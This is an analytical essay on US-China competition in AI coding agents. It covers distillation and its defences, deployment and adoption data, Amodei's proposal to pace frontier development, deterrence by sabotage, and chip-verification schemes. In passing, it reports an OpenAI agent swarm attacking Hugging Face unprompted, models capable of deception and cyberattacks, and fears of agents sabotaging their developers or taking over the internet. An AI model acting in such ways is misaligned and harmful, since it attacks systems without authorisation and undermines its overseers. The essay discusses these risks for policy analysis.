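DeepSeek also developed multi-head latent attention. As a model writes, it has to keep information about every earlier token in memory. DeepSeek's method compresses that information, so the same chip can handle longer texts or more users at once. This is especially useful for coding agents, whose records of files and commands grow very long. Moonshot adopted the method for its Kimi K2 models.

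Distillation can't explain inventions like these, since a model's answers don't contain a new model design. Anthropic, which has accused more Chinese laboratories of distillation than most, acknowledges that they have world-class talent. It says that a lack of compute holds them back, and that distillation and loopholes in export controls keep them close to US developers.

Still, the largest recent advances came from American companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

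### How well countermeasures work

A company can try to make its model's answers less useful to imitators. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) evaluated nine such defences on three tests each, including rewording answers, inserting wrong ones and hiding the model's reasoning. The only large effect among the 27 results came from hiding the reasoning, which cut the imitating model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%.

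None of the defences protected coding. Even when 30% of the teacher's answers were deliberately wrong, the student scored 93.9% on a test of short programs, slightly above the 91.5% it scored with no defence. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help either, probably because working code already shows how to solve the problem. Jiang used small models from a single family and an imitator that didn't filter its data, and a more careful imitator would do better.

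Reinforcement learning weakens the defences further. Javaheri and colleagues altered a teacher model's outputs to harm any model trained on them. The students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, those trained on mildly or moderately altered data had almost caught up. The team also found that the reasoning summaries American companies show customers are nearly as useful for training as the full reasoning.

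The alternative is to keep imitators out. Anthropic looks for many accounts sending similar requests, checks identities more strictly and shares what it finds with other companies. But new accounts replace the ones it bans, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Uren describes a large grey market behind these networks, in which resellers supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. Some resellers pay people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Customers in China pay 70–90% less than the official price for Claude, partly because some resellers also sell records of the conversations to AI developers. Most of the customers are students, programmers and other ordinary users, so the market would exist even if no laboratory wanted to distil models.

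The three agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Jiang's results suggest that the altered answers might not do much harm to a student model's coding.

### If the leader keeps its best agent to itself

Withholding a model is the only reliable defence against distillation. Uren thinks the export controls that Washington briefly placed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. A company that withholds its best model loses sales, and Interconnects doubts that any leading laboratory will soon stop selling access to developers.

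A superhuman coder might be an exception, because it could be worth more to its owner as a research worker than as a product. Suppose a follower relies entirely on copying and takes four months to turn access to a model into an equally good one. The follower stays four months behind if the leader sells each model as soon as it is ready, and ten months behind if the leader holds each one back for six months. If the leader also progresses at 2.5 times the ordinary speed, the earlier estimate for a leader with a superhuman coder, that ten-month lag would equal 25 months of ordinary progress.

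The follower would still benefit indirectly, because it could copy the models that the hidden agent had helped build when those models went on sale. It could also train its own coding agent by reinforcement learning, using tests instead of a teacher model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to the best American models would be a temporary setback. Independent laboratories would suffer most, since large companies such as ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

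### Telling copying from independent progress

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with outputs from American models and one without, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference in their performance would show how much the copying contributed. Chinese companies may already have run such comparisons privately. Sokhansanj suggests that the US government's testing centre study the question, including whether developers could get the same benefit from open-weight models that anyone may use.

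Hidden marks in a model's answers can help prove copying. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes marks that showed up in models trained on the answers, with almost no false alarms. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude is weaker evidence, since the web is full of text that Claude wrote. Neither kind of evidence would show how much the copying helped.

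Models that American companies withhold can help test whether Chinese developers depend on copying. If they do, they should fall behind in whatever only the withheld models can do. In an early case, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, although Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale. That suggests Zhipu did much of the work itself, but it isn't conclusive, because Zhipu could have learned from other strong American models in the meantime. A coding agent that its owner used only in-house for a year would provide a cleaner test. If Chinese agents matched it within a few months, their developers could not have done so by copying its answers.

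## Catching up by faster deployment

A developer with a weaker coding agent can get more from it than the leader gets from a better one if it uses the agent sooner or for more of its work. Wider use speeds up research inside the developer's laboratories and raises output across its country's economy, while a cheap model can win users and revenue abroad. Chinese companies have had their clearest success abroad, but laboratory use is the only one of the three that directly helps a developer build its next model.

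### In the laboratory

Suppose researchers spent 80% of their time coding before they had agents, and any work they don't give to agents still takes as long as it did. The table uses the earlier bottleneck formula to show how many times faster research goes with each of two agents, one much better than the other.

| Share of coding given to agents | Agent 30 times as fast as people | Agent 5 times as fast as people |
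|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 4.4 | 2.8 |

A developer that uses the weaker agent for all its coding gets a 2.8-fold speed-up, much more than a rival that uses the better agent for only half. The rival matches that speed-up once it uses the better agent for about 83% of its coding.

The leading American companies seem to be handing work to coding agents quickly. OpenAI's research compute for coding agents and Anthropic's code output have both grown so fast that a Chinese rival has little room to get ahead just by adopting agents more eagerly. Using agents widely also takes chips, which Chinese developers don't have enough of.

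Evidence from inside Chinese companies is mostly anecdotal. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* describes how Meituan, a delivery company that also trains models, encourages its staff to use its own model for internal work, although many consider it worse than others. Staff use this weaker tool widely, but nobody has published how much time it saves.

Developers can also use what they learn from deployment to improve their agents. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that people who do serious work with American models produce detailed records of failures. Developers use these records to train better models, which then attract more such users. In April 2026 it judged that the American lead in coding agents was large and not shrinking. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since made the size of that lead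 less certain, but this cycle would still favour whoever has the most demanding users. Qian notes that China's industry for producing specialised training data is at a very early stage compared with America's.

### China's targets and what companies do

The AI Plus plan of August 2025, Beijing's main push for wide use of AI, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It's unclear what those percentages measure, according to a *Foreign Policy* article summarised by Minval Politika. If owning a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the targets without any change in how its factories work.

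Qian thinks many Americans mistake such ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as the whole country. Coverage of DeepSeek's models in 2025 fits that description. The international press reported that state companies, hospitals and local governments were rushing to adopt them. Within months, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article, analysts found that the adoption was shallow and slow. Institutions mostly ran the models on stand-alone machines instead of connecting them to their other software. Some small hospitals had no information system to supply the data, and many, especially in the countryside, still kept patient records on paper.

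Something similar happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by an Austrian programmer. *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how engineers in Beijing and Shenzhen helped crowds of people install it on their laptops in March 2026. The *Foreign Affairs* article reports that the excitement soon faded because the agent had security flaws and didn't work well enough.

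Chinese companies have nevertheless moved well beyond experiments. Yicai Global's *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* reports the consultancy Accenture's finding that 88% of the firms that ran AI pilots had moved past the trial stage, up from 46% a year earlier. The share with significant financial gains from AI was still very low. It had been 9% in Accenture's previous report, according to China Daily (2025).

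### Which country uses more AI

Surveys that cover both countries disagree about which is ahead. The first three rows of the table come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, which concludes that it's unclear whether China has any advantage in spreading AI. The last comes from the Slovenian news site 24ur's *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
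|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Morgan Stanley, September 2026 | Respondents using AI at least weekly | 80% | 54% |

Estimates of AI use in a single country vary just as much. Microsoft's percentage implies about 150 million working-age users in China. Only a month later, in December 2025, a Chinese government-controlled internet centre counted more than 600 million generative AI users, according to the Los Angeles Times.

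Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports that 17–20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers put adoption at 69% of firms across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some surveys count a firm as a user if one employee asks a chatbot a question, so a high adoption rate doesn't necessarily mean that much has changed. The managers in the NBER survey reported only small effects on productivity and employment so far.

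China probably has more AI users in total than the US because it has about four times as many people. The surveys don't show that Chinese companies get more work out of AI than American ones, and few companies in either country seem to have gained much yet.

GDP growth figures can also mislead. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's estimate that AI investment will add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American GDP growth this year and less than 0.4 points to China's. These gains would come mainly from building data centres, which raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them productively. The team expects China to spend about $220 billion on AI in 2026, roughly a quarter of the American total.

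### Software and factories

In August 2026, news spread of a survey of 1,181 Chinese and American firms by RAND, an American think tank. Zhou (2026) reproduces parts of the original, *AI Development in the United States and China*, in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. RAND's dataset covers companies that develop AI, so it can't measure how widely other companies use AI.

RAND's researchers collected 26,629 candidates and used a language model to screen them, which left 743 American and 438 Chinese developers. The table gives some of the results reported in HK01's *美國蘭德智庫細查逾1000家中美AI公司 發現中美AI的「真正差異」*.

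| Share of AI developers that | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Train their own foundation models | 19% | 19% |
| Make only software | 61% | 26% |
| Serve manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Serve transport | 15% | 26% |
| Serve health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
| Make humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |
| Build AI only for their own use | 10% | 16% |

The data have large gaps. The researchers relied mainly on English-language sources, couldn't identify the type of model at 68% of the Chinese companies, and had people check only 25 companies. Still, the difference in products is too large to come from classification errors alone. It matters for coding agents because a company that sells only software can ship an agent's code the day it is written, while a company that makes robots or cars also has to build and test the hardware.

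Demand for business software is weak in China as well. The *Foreign Affairs* article puts the American market at about ten times the size of China's, and finds that American companies are more than twice as likely to use cloud computing. Coding agents might eventually help China by writing the missing software cheaply, but a hospital would still have to get its paper records into the new system and persuade its staff to use it.

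China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, five times as many as the United States, according to CSIS. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that using cheap open models in factories, warehouses and robots produces real-world data that American companies can't easily get, even with better models. If so, China could pull ahead in robotics while staying behind in coding, because records of a robot arm at work don't help a coding agent write better training code.

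### Winning users abroad

Serving millions of users takes a lot of chips. Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, estimates that American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, which makes it much harder for Chinese companies to serve that many users. Releasing a model's weights is a way around this, because customers who download the model run it on someone else's chips. The developer can then gain users without using its own chips to serve them.

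Chinese models attract users mainly by their price. According to HK01, they cost a quarter to a fifth as much as American models of the same measured ability. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers as choosing models on practical grounds, by what they can afford and get access to. Asia Society counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 modified versions made by users.

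Downloads don't measure use, because one person can download a model many times or never run it. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, counts the tokens those models process. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites an OpenRouter study in which Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. Huxiu's *兰德报告揭示中美AI竞争新维度* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Chinese models had drawn level with American ones among the most-used models on the service, and that RAND attributes this largely to low prices and near-frontier performance.

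The general public uses Chinese models much less than developers on OpenRouter do. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracked visits to the main chatbot websites. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But by August American sites had about 93% of visits, leaving at most about 7% for Chinese sites. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

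### American companies that use Chinese models

None of these figures covers only coding by American developers. OpenRouter's customers are spread worldwide and use it for many kinds of work. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Chinese models made up only about 10% of American enterprises' use of open models. Start-ups were keener on Chinese models, while larger companies worried about data privacy and a possible ban.

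The most detailed evidence on American companies is the joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published on 20 November 2026. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that no American open-weight model was competitive at the same price and performance, and that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track because anyone can modify and rename a downloaded model.

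Investigators chose the three companies, so the sample isn't representative, and the report can't be used to estimate the share of American coding done with Chinese models. But Cursor is a significant case because when a coding tool adopts a Chinese model, its users may be relying on that model without having chosen it.

The committees' chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They accuse Beijing of trying to create dependence, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The comparison seems too strong for coding models. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, but that is still much easier than rebuilding a telephone network, and Cursor's users already switch models often.

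China also gains less commercially than the popularity of its models suggests. When a customer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer earns little and doesn't see the failure records that would help it train the next version. Some of the economic benefit also goes to America. CSIS points out that Airbnb's use of Qwen counts as American adoption of AI.

Cheap rivals can still hurt the leader. When Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that the model threatened American companies' prices and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If prices fell far enough, American developers would have less to spend on chips, but Noahpinion finds that for now they have far more revenue than their Chinese rivals.

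China may stop giving its models away. According to the chairmen, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Hsu reports in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some models. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) sees this as a choice to guard a technology instead of making the world dependent on it. Foreign users could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date without updates.

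### When the leader keeps its best agent in-house

If the leader were six months ahead but waited eight months before selling each new model, a follower that released its models immediately would have the better product on the market. The leader's own researchers would still be using an agent six months ahead of the follower's, but the follower could win customers and collect valuable training data from those who use its own service.

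The follower's research would still be slower than the leader's. By the earlier rule of thumb, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.45. The table shows how much more research compute a follower with unchanged staff and agents would need to match the leader's speed-up.

| Speed-up from the leader's in-house agent | Extra compute the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.8 times as much |
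| 2.6 times | 8 times as much |
| 4 times | 22 times as much |

New customers might pay for 1.8 times as much compute within a year or two, but are very unlikely to pay for 22 times as much, and export controls would stop a Chinese company from buying many of the chips anyway. If the agent is a superhuman coder, a company would therefore gain more from using it in-house than from releasing it, at least over the first year or two. If the agent speeds up research only slightly, the follower could narrow the gap by winning the market.

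The leader gets most of this benefit whether or not it sells the agent. Holding the agent back helps research mainly by making the agent harder to copy and by freeing the chips that would have served customers. If those chips doubled the compute available for research, research would go about 37% faster. A company can also sell an older model while its researchers use the newest one, and keep much of its revenue.

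How much a company loses by holding a model back depends on its reason for doing so. Anthropic held Mythos back for fear of hacking, but according to Noahpinion, its own staff had the model from February 2026, two months before the company released even a limited preview. If a company fears that the agent itself might sabotage its work, it can't safely use the agent in-house either. It then loses the research benefit as well as the sales, and a follower willing to take the risk could gain ground in both.

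### Better statistics

To compare the two economies, researchers would have to ask similar firms in both countries the same questions at the same time. The most useful question is how much of a firm's work agents complete. The next most useful is whether output per worker rises faster at firms that use agents more than at similar firms that use them less. If output per worker rose faster in China for several years, that would be good evidence for the deployment route.

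Tool makers such as Anysphere could publish each model's share of finished coding tasks by customer country. Those figures would include the downloaded models that OpenRouter misses. AI developers' revenue from foreign customers would show whether popularity abroad is funding more research.

Assessing the trade-off between using a model in-house and releasing it requires figures that only the developers have: when their researchers start using each model, when customers get it, and how much research speeds up in between. To allow a comparison with US developers, Chinese developers would have to publish the same figures, including how much of the work their coding agents do. A Chinese developer with a weaker agent but a larger research speed-up would be the clearest sign that faster deployment can make up for a worse model.

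## What the leader can do with its lead

A leader that has a superhuman coder, or is close to having one, can try to extend its lead, use some of that lead to make its systems safer, obstruct its rival, or bargain with it. Most real proposals combine these options. The best-known one, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, combines slowing down at home with obstructing China and seeking an agreement with it.

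### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts from two developments in the summer of 2026. AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and METR's later findings at Anthropic support this. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

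Safety work needs time and can now make good use of it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

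In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

He wants a year or two, but he also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Slowing down until the lead was gone would therefore provide a year at most. Any more time would require a longer lead or China slowing down too. His plan therefore has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with governments such as China's.

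### Anthropic's measures

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

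Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

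### What the delays cost

A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days delays the next model by W × (1 − 1/g) days.

Suppose the new model would make research 1.25 times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company does 90 days' work at the old speed. It would have done the same work in 72 days with the new model, so the wait sets the company back 18 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the wait sets the company back 45 days.

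The table gives the total delay over four successive models, assuming that each takes at least as long to build as the wait.

| Wait for each model | Each model speeds up research 1.25 times | Each model doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 48 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 72 days | 180 days |

Anthropic's own rule uses up very little of a six-month lead. In the middle column, a 90-day wait uses up about 40% of that lead, roughly what the leader gained in a year in the earlier example, where a follower short of chips went from 6 months behind to 8.4. In the last column, a 90-day wait uses up the whole six months, but four doublings would make research 16 times as fast, the kind of runaway Amodei wants to prevent.

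The wait also limits how many times a year a company can use one model to help build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. The wait hardly matters today, but it would matter a great deal if AI could build its own successor in a week.

If Anthropic had made no progress during the six-week training delay, it would have lost 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a 12-month lead, and nearly half of the three months by which the best downloadable Chinese model trails. The actual loss is smaller because only one training run was delayed, and that run can use whatever the company's researchers discover in the meantime.

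### Objections to pacing

President Trump rejected the idea within days of the first essay. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his argument that the United States is ahead and can't risk losing its lead. But racing ahead may not give the leader any more time. In the earlier example, a superhuman coder more than doubles the capability gap, but a follower with enough chips is still six months behind. A leader that raced first and planned to be careful later would still have only six months to be careful, and its models would be more dangerous by then.

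Trump's position is stronger if a short lead can be decisive, for example in hacking, because a country would then have good reason not to give up even six weeks.

Others distrust the proposal because it comes from a leading developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, who says rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow would let incumbents shut everyone else out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

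Amodei replies that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, which is why he wants a law, and that obeying that law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A waiting period also burdens the leading companies most, since a start-up without a frontier model has nothing to hold back. Le Pogam's complaint applies more strongly to audits and risk reports, which cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. Neither point answers Le Pogam's question about the officials.

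Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's restraint either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which makes the delay more believable because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the rest if they had enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that they do, since the companies have intellectual property to protect and haven't given evaluators everything an employee would see.

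Chinese critics called the first essay a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling it an attempt to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge is partly fair, because Amodei does want to keep China behind and would then ask it to coordinate from that position. But the slowdown would apply to American companies first, which counts against the claim that he is seeking a monopoly.

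Qian objects that no lead will ever seem large enough. Evaluations have put Chinese models months behind for the past year, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up, citing its electricity, engineers or data. She finds that these advantages would do little to improve China's best models during a slowdown, so she thinks the obstacle to slowing down is anxiety rather than the size of the gap. The usual remedy is to get further ahead first, partly through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to slow.

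One way around this is to base the decision on the level of danger instead of the size of the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government define in advance when automated research becomes a severe risk. Past that threshold, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI. They aren't sure that pacing is worth its downsides, and recommend only preparing for it. A government could also promise to use a fixed share of the measured lag for pacing. Half of a three-month lag is six weeks, about as long as Anthropic's delay, though people would then argue about how to count unreleased models.

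Mowshowitz thinks the measures are much too weak. He argues that the required tests and reports would have little effect on a company determined to game them, and that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely at all. He also thinks America's lead is more secure than Amodei does, so he considers competition with China a poor reason for such weak measures. Amodei answers that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and the world would lose AI's benefits. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

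So far other companies haven't matched Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, and a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### Obstructing the rival

Trump and Amodei agree that China mustn't catch up. Amodei wants policymakers to end sales of advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a large lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

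The Trump administration has done less than Amodei asks. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that it has held back from tougher action against smuggling through Southeast Asia and from sanctioning Chinese companies for distillation. One reason is that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components, so a trade fight could slow American AI developers as well as Chinese ones.

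Obstruction can make bargaining harder, but it can also help. Fist and colleagues want to extend the lead partly because a larger lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. If China expected to fall further behind, it would have more reason to accept a deal, provided it trusted the United States to keep its side.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The follower can threaten to obstruct too. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this threat already restrains both countries. A state that races for superiority endangers every state if it loses control of its AI, and could dominate its rivals if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and their means range from covert sabotage of training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang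 call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on visibility. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI research advances gradually in buildings that also serve ordinary customers. A superhuman coder would make progress even harder to detect, because its owner could speed up research on existing chips without building anything visible to satellites. A rival might notice too late or attack because of a false alarm.

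Sabotage may also achieve little. Ruining a three-month training run would erase at most half of a six-month lead, and the leader would still have its algorithms, its staff and copies of its earlier models. Destroying the data centres would do lasting harm, but it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. And if the follower expects the leader to harden its data centres soon, it has a reason to strike early, which is destabilising.

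Supporters of deterrence can reply that even an uncertain deterrent can make a government cautious, and that spying on AI companies already gives states some warning. Clear red lines and some openness about large projects would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but the two governments would have to negotiate both.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Neither side promised to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly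 where it is" and that China took the same position.

Xi spoke more about risk, saying that the two countries have the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). This is closer to Amodei's concern than to the warning that month from China's security minister, which was about hackers and political stability, but it is far from an offer to restrain Chinese companies.

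The hotline needs much work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

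Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. He reasons, according to VOA, that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A hotline suits that situation because it does not slow either side down. It could prevent a runaway agent from starting a war, but it does not give either side more time for safety work.

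### What inspectors could check

A deal to slow down would need verification as well as a hotline, since each side would gain by cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because developers can't build frontier models without it. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors can trace the chips through sales records. Chips could also prove their location by answering signals with a secret key, although someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

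*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, countries would install simple monitoring hardware in each data centre. A separate data centre that both sides trusted would then check the records without revealing either side's secrets. Inspectors could use this to confirm that nobody was carrying out a forbidden training run.

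The tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

Some activities would remain hard to check. A developer could spread a training run over many small sites, and nobody can count algorithms, because they are ideas. Amodei's waiting period would be especially difficult to enforce between countries, because an agent writing code for the next model looks much like one writing code for a customer. Inspectors would have to know when each model was finished and what it did afterwards, which requires the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to verify,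 because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but it wouldn't stop a superhuman coder from improving algorithms.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most ambitious plan for a deal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario, which is mainly a recommendation rather than a forecast, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The biggest difference from Amodei's plan is that America gives up its lead. Developers make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

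Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes how the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, moving them to data centres that both countries can inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

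Eventually either government could remotely halt the chips in the data centres, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. It serves the same purpose as the threat of sabotage, but both sides agree to it in advance and it requires no bombing.

The planners estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% would keep about one sixty-seventh of its original computing power. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little under four years the hidden chips could train what all its chips could train at the start (ln 67 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.8). A secret project would also benefit from the open research. The planners think such a project would still need more than a decade to set off runaway self-improvement, so the deal has to achieve its aims within that time. Treaties also break down, and Alexander notes that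 the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Some critics called the chip rules a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that American factories and pharmacies already accept similar registration and inspection for medicines such as Xanax, which remains cheap. The comparison works for paperwork, but the chip rules could also let a foreign government switch off chips, a power no foreign government has over pharmacies.

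Politics is the harder problem. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. The plan does give China a selfish reason to agree, because a country that is losing should welcome an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the country in the lead has a selfish reason to refuse, and the scenario assumes that America chooses wisely. To agree, an American president would have to believe that winning the race was about as dangerous as losing it, as the group argued in AI 2027.

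The timetable is also out of date. The deal comes in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have been fully automated, but in November 2026 the same forecasters said they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. If the new forecast is right, the two governments would have to start building it now, before agreeing on anything, or be prepared to shut down data centres while they wait.
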